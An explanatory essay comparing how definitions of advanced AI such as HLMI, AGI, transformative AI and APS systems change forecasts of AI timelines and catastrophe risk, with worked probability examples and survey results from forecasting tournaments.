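# Different Definitions of Advanced AI in Forecasts of Timelines and Risk

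## Why must a timeline forecast and a risk forecast refer to the same event?

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually combine the probability that some advanced form of AI arrives by a given date with the probability of a catastrophe once it has arrived. Forecasters use several names for this advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence, transformative AI and APS systems, and each has its own requirements. Their risk estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Finding the source of such a disagreement requires comparing the separate probabilities behind each estimate,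 which works only if those probabilities refer to the same events.

### Subjective and conditional probabilities

Risk forecasts can't be calculated from the frequency of past AI catastrophes, so they are subjective probabilities. Each expresses how strongly one person expects an event, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Such probabilities can be checked across many events. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen. This method can't check a forecast of a single event decades away. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats expert estimates as useful inputs to policy while granting that nobody has access to an "objective" probability of doom.

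A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives several, from a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Neither figure accounts for how likely rapid progress is, so quoting the 10% alone as the experts' estimate of the danger leaves out the condition that progress is rapid.

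### Medians and superforecasters

"The median expert" refers to the middle answer when a group's answers are ordered from lowest to highest, not to a particular person. A few extreme answers hardly change the median, though they can change an average a lot. However, the median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

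Multiplying the median timeline forecast by the median risk forecast also may not give the median forecast for both events happening. Suppose three forecasters put the probability that some advanced AI arrives at 90%, 50% and 20%, and the probability of catastrophe if it arrives at 2%, 40% and 10%, respectively. Multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities gives 1.8%, 20% and 2%, so the median is 2%. Multiplying the median probability of arrival (50%) by the median probability of catastrophe (10%) gives 5%.

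Many of the lowest published risk estimates come from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament that began in 2011, ranked them by accuracy, and called the top 60 superforecasters. The organisers had to write each question so that nobody could argue afterwards about whether the event had happened, a standard that questions about advanced AI seldom meet.

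Superforecasters' track record also does not cover such long-range forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast events as far off as 2100. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledges that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a span. Its later report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then. Superforecasters and experts scored about equally well overall, but on four measures of AI progress the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Short-run accuracy did not correlate with views on long-run risk. Being a superforecaster is therefore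 a reason to take someone's risk estimate seriously, but it is not enough to decide whose estimate to trust.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. An existential catastrophe, in the usage that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, destroys humanity's long-term potential. *Extinction of the human species* includes extinction, irrecoverable collapse and some lasting dystopias in this category. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects simply equating the term with extinction, partly because humanity will eventually die out anyway.

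Forecasting studies need outcomes they can score. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023), a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, defined catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below 1 million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI systems hold all the power while many millions of people live on in a rich economy, though many people who speak of "doom" would call that a catastrophe.

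Other studies define the event by how many people die. The XPT had one question on whether AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and another on whether it would cause human extinction, which included a fall in population to below 5,000. Superforecasters gave the first a median probability of 2.13% by 2100 and the second 0.38%. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study that polled 272 experts, uses a much lower threshold, counting more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. The threshold made a large difference in the institute's 2026 survey. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, but only a 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid progress) chance that one would kill a tenth of humanity.

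Whether two groups disagree substantially can depend on which event they are forecasting. The two groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* ended with medians of 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, but 40% and 30% for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

### The identity

Let C be a catastrophe caused by AI, with a definition and a date, and let T be the arrival of a stated kind of advanced AI by a stated date. Every possible future either contains T or does not, so

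P(C) = P(T) × P(C given T) + P(C and not T).

P(T), the timeline factor, is the probability that this kind of AI arrives by the date. P(C given T), the conditional factor, is the probability of catastrophe given that it has arrived. The last term, the residual risk, is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe without T having happened. The threshold is the level of AI that the definition of T requires.

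Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 400 of them, the advanced AI arrives by the date, and 40 of those end in an AI catastrophe. The timeline factor is 40%, the conditional factor is 10%, and their product is 4%. In the other 600 futures, the advanced AI does not arrive by the date, but 12 still end in an AI catastrophe, a residual risk of 1.2%. The total risk of catastrophe is 52 in 1,000, or 5.2%.

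Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of the same sum with a quite different T. A worried participant starts with a risk estimate of 25% and considers an event T that has a 20% chance of happening. If T happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%; if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The sum is 20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%. T is good news here, and nearly all the risk comes from the case where it does not happen. The identity is easy to misuse because it holds for any T.

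People tend to forget the residual risk. Part of it comes from AI that causes great harm without reaching the threshold, for instance when a government or a terrorist group uses it. Another part comes from mismatched dates. If T means arrival by 2070 and C means catastrophe by 2100, then an AI that arrives in 2080 and causes a catastrophe in 2090 counts as C without T.

A forecaster can also define C so that there is no residual. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith's T is that it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build APS systems, roughly AI that plans and acts with an understanding of its situation. His C is a catastrophe that such systems cause by seeking power against their makers' intentions, so it cannot happen without them. He gives T a probability of 65%. His later premises, each conditional on those before it, multiply to about 8%, which makes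 the probability of C about 5%. Carlsmith notes that he leaves out other scenarios, such as AI that empowers the wrong people. An estimate of the total risk from AI would have to include those scenarios, some of which could happen without APS systems.

### Two ways to arrive at a low number

Forecasters split the risk like this because the same total can rest on opposite beliefs. Suppose two people both put the risk at 1%, ignoring the residual. One thinks the advanced AI is very unlikely to arrive by the date but dangerous if it does (5% × 20%). This is timeline scepticism, where the risk estimate is low because the timeline factor is low. The other expects the AI to arrive and do little harm (80% × 1.25%). This is conditional optimism, where the conditional factor is low. If the AI arrives by the date, the sceptic's estimate rises from 1% to 20%, while the optimist's rises only to 1.25%.

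Scepticism about timelines and scepticism about risk are both common among people who work on AI. Field surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, using a single definition of AGI. Some 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which combines timeline scepticism with a judgement about priorities. Two other statements concerned the danger, not dates: 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The percentages are rough because only about one in ten of the people invited responded.

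*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* is a clear case of conditional optimism. It gives an 85% chance that AGI, defined as AI that outperforms humans at all significant cognitive tasks, will arrive by 2040. This is its timeline factor. Even if all of the 2.76% risk came from AGI arriving by that date, the conditional factor would be at most 2.76% ÷ 0.85, or about 3.2%. Evidence that AGI is close would hardly change the 2.76% estimate, which already assumes that AGI will probably arrive by 2040.

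Evidence about AI systems' goals, control and human defences would move a risk sceptic. A timeline sceptic has more reason to look at trends in computing power and at what the newest systems can do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the same distinction, treating timelines as a precondition, and misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims.

Disputes about existential risk often involve both factors. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagree. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements were over causes, meaning what would lead to what, and about 26% were over forecasts. These categories match the two factors only loosely, since what they call a forecast can also be a claim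 about how gradually AI will improve. Their advice still applies. Disputes over forecasts can shrink as events unfold, and disputes over causes can shrink through research and critical tests, but a dispute over definitions first requires translating between the definitions.

### One T throughout

The same person, with the same beliefs, can split the 1,000 futures again at a higher threshold. Suppose that only 200 of the 400 futures with advanced AI reach this threshold, and that 30 of those 200 end in catastrophe.

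| Threshold | Timeline factor | Conditional factor | Residual risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40% | 10% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Higher | 20% | 15% | 2.2% | 5.2% |

The person's views on timelines and on the danger of AI are the same in both rows, and only the meaning of T has changed. All three parts change as a result and still give the same total. Each row is correct, but multiplying the timeline factor from one row by the conditional factor from the other does not give the probability of any event.

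The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of AGI before 2100 as 80%. In another survey, the same panel gave a 10% risk of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid. These figures can't be multiplied to get an overall risk, because they refer to different events. AGI in the first survey means AI that beats most professionals at non-physical work, at a limited cost, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists. In the second survey's rapid scenario, AI also matches or surpasses the best humans at physical tasks, and does so by 2030 rather than at any time this century.

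Even one person's timeline and risk forecasts can refer to different events. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that individual forecasters often use different definitions of AGI at different times. Someone may have a modest system in mind when asked how soon AGI will come, and a nearly godlike one when asked whether it would be dangerous.

If one forecaster gives a conditional factor of 10% and another gives 15%, they may disagree about the danger, or they may hold the same views and define T differently, as in the table. A shared T would not remove all disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that differing definitions of AGI explain much of the apparent disagreement over timelines, but that a good deal remains among people who share both definitions and data. Without a shared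 T, nobody can tell this remaining disagreement from a difference in definitions. T therefore has to be the same event in both of a person's factors and in those of everyone else in the comparison, but published forecasts often use different events.

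## What do AGI, HLMI, transformative AI and APS systems each require?

Some definitions of advanced AI set a threshold for capability, such as being able to do every job that people do now. Others set one for effect on the world, such as making the economy grow ten times faster, and some combine the two. AI can meet one kind of threshold without meeting the other, because laws, prices or distrust may keep people from using a capable machine, and machines that lack many human abilities may still change the world. The definitions also differ on whether physical work counts, how cheap the AI must be, whether it must pursue goals, and whether somebody must have built it.

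### HLMI and the full automation of labour

The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. In an early survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom applied it to machines that match or beat a typical person in most professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined it much more demandingly, as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition was intended to capture what people mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI". Grace and colleagues note that, other things being equal, surveys using the less demanding definition should give earlier dates.

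Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about this definition again in 2023. Respondents were told to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive while every human worker still had a job.

Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. This doesn't change the threshold for HLMI, but it makes their answers conditional probabilities. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 60% chance by some date on this assumption, but sees a 10% chance that a war or disaster stops AI research first. That person's timeline factor is 90% × 60%, or 54%.

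Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group about the "full automation of labour" instead, the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist largely of tasks, and Grace and colleagues think that HLMI either implies full automation or suggests that it is close, though they call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. The researchers they surveyed nevertheless put the two events decades apart. Full automation less clearly implies HLMI, since machines that could do every occupation might still fail at a task nobody does for a living.

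### AGI as a standard for non-physical work

Several recent definitions of AGI leave out physical work. One of the most detailed is the definition the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2026. It requires the AI to be commercially available. In each primarily non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so professionals who get better with the help of AI don't raise the threshold.

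Such a system could still fail at one task in ten in every occupation. A company that needs those tasks done will keep some of its staff, so AGI in this sense does not mean that AI can replace all office workers. A footnote in the institute's announcement gives a looser version, in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher standard of quality than the 90th percentile and has no cost limit.

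METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, likewise leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI. The AI must automate nearly all other work to the standard of an expert, even complicated projects that take months. Its definition has no cost requirement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones. The first major one is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines "AGI" as TED-AI. The project now forecasts when these milestones would arrive if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasts are therefore conditional, like those in the HLMI surveys, and the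 milestones would arrive later if a government slowed AI development.

The AI Futures Project has also used the abbreviation HLMI, but in its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* it stands for *human-level* machine intelligence and means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Unlike the HLMI of Grace and colleagues, this AI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than a human worker.

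### AGI as a list of tests

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions, each of which lists tests for a single system to pass. In the wording from around 2022, the weaker question had four:

- a Turing test, in which the machine has to pass for human in conversation
- a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns
- the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

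The stronger question required a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions from many academic fields, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car in a robotics test.

The XPT's question about "advanced AI" had a similar list of requirements: the two-hour Turing test, the questions from many fields, the programming problems and the Atari game. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar places it between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. But a system could in principle meet the requirements of the stronger Metaculus question and fail the XPT's, because the stronger Metaculus question doesn't include the Atari game.

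Outsiders can check whether a system passes the tests. But the tests are only a proxy for general ability, and a system might pass all of them without being able to do most jobs. Another XPT question depended instead on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which leaves the definition to his judgement.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" to explain which kind of AI mattered most to Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he wanted a term for AI's potential impact that would avoid debates about, for instance, whether machines could be conscious. He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

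Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who come across this definition misunderstand it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change following the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars.

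Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly human cost.
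- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon.

The description about jobs and wages sets a capability threshold, although people usually think of transformative AI as defined by its effects. AI could meet that threshold before the economy changed at all. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he expects that anything meeting the detailed one would probably meet the rough one too.

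In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain and evolution as reference points. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to about 32%.

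Filan asked whether a definition based on impact left it unclear what the software would do, and Cotra agreed that it lacked concreteness. Her model therefore estimates when it would become affordable to train a single AI model that, with many copies in use, could bring about the transition. This capability threshold is a proxy for the effect, which could come earlier if several specialised systems produced it together, or later if training data ran short. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky's later summary of her work on his blog Cold Takes, uses a different proxy, which he calls PASTA: AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress.

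A survey of XPT participants after the tournament used a simpler definition. Hadshar reports that it counted as transformative AI any scenario in which world output in a year is more than 15% above the highest of any earlier full year. At 15% a year the economy doubles about every five years, so this is less than half of Cotra's growth rate. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries from a slump. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then returned to 100, it would have grown by 25% without meeting the threshold. The definition doesn't require AI to cause the growth. It also excludes an AI that destroys civilisation before speeding up the economy.

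### AGI at $25 an hour

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used another definition when it offered prizes for arguments that would change its probabilities about AI. A panel of superforecasters chosen by the company Good Judgment was to check the fund's decisions. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could pay the prizes, but people have continued to use the definition.

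Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, describe a hypothetical world in which AI can fully substitute for human labour. In that world, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Different programs can do different jobs, and some companies have only AI managers and workers.

However, AGI doesn't require this world to come about. AI that powers a "comparably profound transformation", economic or otherwise, also counts. Beckstead and colleagues think that PASTA would probably qualify. Human extinction, or a drastic limit on humanity's future potential, counts automatically. The definition can therefore be met by AI's capabilities or by its effects, including the catastrophe itself. An AI that caused human extinction by the date would count as AGI, however limited its other abilities, so it could not contribute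 to the residual risk.

The Future Fund's $25 limit is fixed, whereas HLMI has to cost less than the human and LEAP allows up to five times the human cost. If a lawyer costs $200 an hour and software does the same work for $100, the software is cheap enough for HLMI and LEAP but too expensive for the Future Fund. If a call-centre worker costs $5 an hour and the software costs $20, it is cheap enough for the Future Fund and LEAP but too expensive for HLMI.

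Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023, which again asked whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and how dangerous it would be if it arrived by 2070. But it changed the definition to roughly AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at about human cost or less. The new definition dropped the $25 limit and required "nearly all" valuable tasks rather than every job.

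### APS systems

Joe Carlsmith had the narrower purpose of identifying AI systems that might disempower humanity by seeking power for themselves. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* explains that transformative AI doesn't suit this purpose because AI that disempowered everyone would be transformative by definition, but disempowerment is the outcome he wanted to forecast. He instead describes systems with three properties, which he abbreviates as APS.

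**Advanced capabilities.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It needn't be good at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He prefers one that errs towards being necessary, so he includes some systems that might be too weak to threaten anyone.

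**Agentic planning** means that the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its output to promote some objective. The objectives needn't be long-term, and the system may plan only while working on an assigned task.

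A system has **strategic awareness** if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a human could what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use this understanding when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

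Nobody has to have built such a system for Carlsmith's threshold to be met. Incentives and deployment are matters for his later premises.

### The definitions compared

In this table, "agency" means the AI must pursue objectives by planning. "Nobody named" means the definition does not specify who would decide whether the event had happened.

| Definition | Capability or effect | Breadth of tasks | Physical work needed | Cost limit | Agency needed | Possible or actual | Who decides |
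|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Capability | Every task | Yes | Below human cost | No | Possible | Nobody named |
| Full automation of labour | Capability | Every occupation | Yes | Below human cost | No | Possible | Nobody named |
| Karnofsky's TAI, rough | Effect | Any that suffice | No | None | No | Transition under way | Each person's judgement |
| Karnofsky's TAI, detailed | Either | Science, most work, or one decisive technology | Depends on the route | Roughly human cost, for the work route | No | Depends on the route | Each person's judgement |
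| Cotra's TAI | Effect | Any that suffice | No | None | No | Growth has sped up | Nobody named |
| TAI as 15% growth | Effect | None stated | No | None | No | Growth has happened | Output statistics |
| APS systems | Capability | Some tasks that confer power | No | Financially feasible | Yes | Possible | Nobody named |
| AGI at $25 an hour | Either | Every job, or any that suffice | For the job route | $25 an hour, for the job route | No | Programs exist, or transformation has happened | Nobody named |
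| Metaculus, weaker | Capability | Four tests | No | None | No | Built and announced | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, stronger | Capability | Four harder tests | Yes | None | No | Built and announced | Metaculus |
| LEAP's AGI | Capability | 90% of non-physical tasks in each non-physical occupation | No | Five times human cost | No | On the market | Majority of the panel |
| Automated Coder | Capability | Writing software | No | Worth it to the leading company | No | Built | Nobody named |
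| TED-AI | Capability | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None | No | Built | Nobody named |

Only the APS definition requires agency. LEAP's definition of AGI is unusual in requiring that the AI be on the market. If a company built a system that met LEAP's other conditions but kept it for internal use, the system could be a TED-AI but would not be AGI by LEAP's definition.

### Which definitions imply which

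One definition implies another if, in every possible future where the first is met by a given date, the second is also met by then. A consistent forecaster therefore can't give the first a higher probability than the second. If neither implies the other, either can have the higher probability.

Few of these definitions strictly imply another. The HLMI of Grace and colleagues implies Müller and Bostrom's older version, because machines that beat human workers at every task can carry out most professions. It also implies Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI, because it satisfies the description about jobs and wages. Cotra's tenfold faster growth implies the 15% threshold, since an economy that doubles every two and a half years grows by more than 15% a year. None of these implications holds in reverse.

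AI could be transformative without beating humans at everything. Karnofsky's examples include AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, speeding up science enormously while remaining poor at other work. Hadshar quotes Cotra's remark that HLMI is a stronger condition than transformative AI, which machines could bring about by complementing human workers. HLMI does require stronger abilities, but it doesn't strictly imply a transformation, because its definition concerns "feasibility, not adoption" and so allows machines that nobody uses. If a government banned the machines, or they caused a catastrophe before they affected growth, HLMI could arrive without the tenfold growth ever happening.

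HLMI doesn't imply APS systems either. Its "unaided machines" could be millions of specialised programs and robots with no objectives of their own. People disagree about whether anyone would build HLMI that way. Carlsmith notes that tasks such as translation and classifying proteins don't seem to need agentic planning, and that specialised systems may need less of it. But planning and strategic awareness are useful for many tasks, and highly capable systems may be easiest to train if they have both. Anyone convinced by these last two points will expect HLMI to include APS systems in practice.

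APS systems also don't require HLMI. An AI that outperformed every human at hacking and political strategy, and planned with an understanding of power, would be an APS system even if it couldn't cook or drive. APS systems could therefore arrive well before HLMI, though HLMI could also arrive without them.

TED-AI nearly implies LEAP's AGI, but a TED-AI that cost a hundred times as much as a human expert would be too expensive to qualify. LEAP's AGI doesn't imply TED-AI, because a system can beat the 90th percentile without matching the top experts.

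### A test case: software that does all remote work

Imagine software that does every job a person can do remotely, better than the best professionals and for a small fraction of the cost of any human worker. It has no robot body. It can work on an assigned project for months, but it has no plans of its own beyond that project. It has just gone on sale, and the economy hasn't changed yet.

| Definition | Does the software count? | Reason |
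|---|---|---|
| HLMI | No | It can't do physical tasks |
| Full automation of labour | Probably not | Many occupations are physical |
| Karnofsky's TAI, rough | Not yet | No transition has happened |
| Karnofsky's TAI, detailed | Unclear | Depends on remote work's share of world wages, or on the software's part in science |
| Cotra's TAI | Not yet | Growth hasn't sped up |
| TAI as 15% growth | Not yet | Output hasn't jumped |
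| APS systems | Probably | Long-term objectives aren't necessary |
| AGI at $25 an hour | Not yet | It can't do every job, but could still transform the world |
| Metaculus, weaker | Very probably | It can take all four tests on a computer |
| Metaculus, stronger | No | It can't assemble the model car |
| LEAP's AGI | Yes, once most of the panel agrees | Physical work doesn't count |
| Automated Coder | Yes | Software engineering is remote work |
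| TED-AI | Yes | It does virtually all cognitive tasks |

Whether the software would meet the definition of full automation depends on the word "could". The definition requires only that people could build the machines, and software that outperforms every engineer might soon design the robots it lacks. For a separate list of 39 narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year. By that standard, the software would meet the definition only if robots good enough for every physical occupation were less than a year away.

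The software closely resembles Cotra's "virtual human", a program that can do a remote worker's job about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person. She thought this would be enough to transform the economy, so she would presumably expect the software to become transformative AI. But businesses would first have to adopt it, and shortages of factories, energy or robots could hold back growth for years. If the software went on sale in 2035 and growth sped up in 2042, LEAP's AGI would have arrived by 2040 but Cotra's transformative AI would not. A catastrophe that the software caused in 2038 would come after the arrival of LEAP's AGI, but it would count as residual risk if T were Cotra's transformative AI.

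Whether the software is an APS system depends on how it does its work. It doesn't need long-term plans, because Carlsmith counts planning that lasts only as long as a task. Remote work includes military strategy, cybersecurity and running companies, which are hard to do well without understanding how people gain and lose power. The software is an APS system if it uses that understanding to plan its assigned work, but not if it only produces answers without choosing them to achieve an objective, even if it does every remote job equally well.

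## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

The surest way to measure the effect of a definition is to ask the same people about several kinds of advanced AI on the same day, but hardly anyone has done this. Most published dates come from different groups, who answered in different years and formats, so two dates can differ for several reasons besides the definitions. The 2022 XPT comes closest, because its participants forecast four versions of advanced AI within about eight months.

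### One tournament, four definitions

The tournament lasted four months and ended on 31 October 2022. Its experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant events they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but it also rewards them for guessing the consensus.

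Hadshar reports that about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 24 experts, out of 169 participants, forecast timelines, and that only five or nine of those experts specialised in AI. A follow-up survey of the participants between November 2022 and February 2023 was answered by 78 superforecasters and up to 59 experts, including 23 AI specialists. They filled it in alone, with no reward for accuracy. The table gives the median answers from both sets of forecasts.

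| Event | Source | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" that passes four tests | Tournament | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Tournament | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Tournament | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | Tournament | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI as a cheap substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, by 2070 | Follow-up survey | 13% | 25% | 20% |
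| Transformative AI as 15% growth by 2070 | Follow-up survey | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

The superforecasters thought "advanced AI" more likely than not by 2070, but gave transformative AI only about a one in 26 chance. Their forecasts therefore depend heavily on the definition used. The definition matters less for the AI experts. Changing it from labour substitution to 15% growth cuts the superforecasters' median by more than two thirds, but the experts' by only a quarter.

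The uncertainty around the medians is also wide. The superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' ran from 2029 to 2097.

### Real differences between the events

A consistent forecaster should give different answers to these questions. Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists while it is still too expensive to replace most workers, and AI that could replace them might not raise growth to 15% a year. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI exists by 2070, roughly three times their 13% for labour substitution. Some of that gap surely reflects a real difference between the events.

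A definition can also push back the forecast date for reasons that have little to do with how powerful AI is. One XPT team doubted that anyone would try to build a system with exactly the four abilities that "advanced AI" required. The definition might then not be met until a far more capable system happened to have all four. Another team pointed out that researchers might lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in the definition, and test their systems on some other game.

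Some XPT participants also allowed for humanity not surviving long enough to build advanced AI. The latest date in one team's forecast was "never", because its members put the long-run chance of human extinction above 5%. The researchers surveyed about HLMI had to set such possibilities aside, so their timeline factor should be higher than the XPT participants' would have been for the same event, even if both groups hold the same views about AI.

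### Inconsistent answers

Other differences can't come from the definitions. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but a 3.8% chance that this would happen by 2070. These forecasts are inconsistent, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The gap was larger for the experts as a group, who gave 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070, and for the AI experts, who gave 5% and 15%.

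If the same people answered both questions, at least some of them must have contradicted themselves, because the median for 2070 could exceed the median for 2100 only if someone gave 2070 the higher probability. The wording may have misled them, since the question about 2070 used the term "transformative AI" and the one about 2100 mentioned only economic output. Someone who reacted to the term and skimmed the definition could have given the earlier date a higher probability.

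Answers about AGI were also contradictory. Only about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI a probability of 50% or more by 2070, but about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. People seem more willing to agree that AGI is coming than to give it a high probability.

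Hadshar also describes an indirect estimate, which uses some of the superforecasters' tournament forecasts as inputs to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. This gives about a 35% chance that enough computing power to train transformative AI will be attainable by 2070, nine times the 3.8% that superforecasters gave when asked about transformative AI directly. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the model's other inputs are Cotra's own and having enough computing power is not the same as 15% growth. But someone who knew only the superforecasters' inputs would have guessed that they expected transformative AI much sooner than they said.

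### Different people and circumstances

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the tournament had closed and while people were still answering the follow-up survey. The survey also had a larger sample and no incentives. One question allows a rough check on the combined effect of these changes, because participants forecast 15% growth by 2100 in both the tournament and the survey.

The superforecasters' median barely moved, from 2.75% to 3%. Unless several effects cancelled out, the changed circumstances made little difference to their views on growth. Those circumstances could have affected views on AGI more, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between 42% and 13%.

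The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, and the AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%. The change in sample is a likelier explanation than ChatGPT, which gave experts little reason to become more doubtful that AI will transform the economy. The tournament figures used in this comparison came from ten experts, five of them AI specialists, while the later figures came from 58 experts, 23 of them AI specialists. Adding 18 people to a group of five can change its median a great deal.

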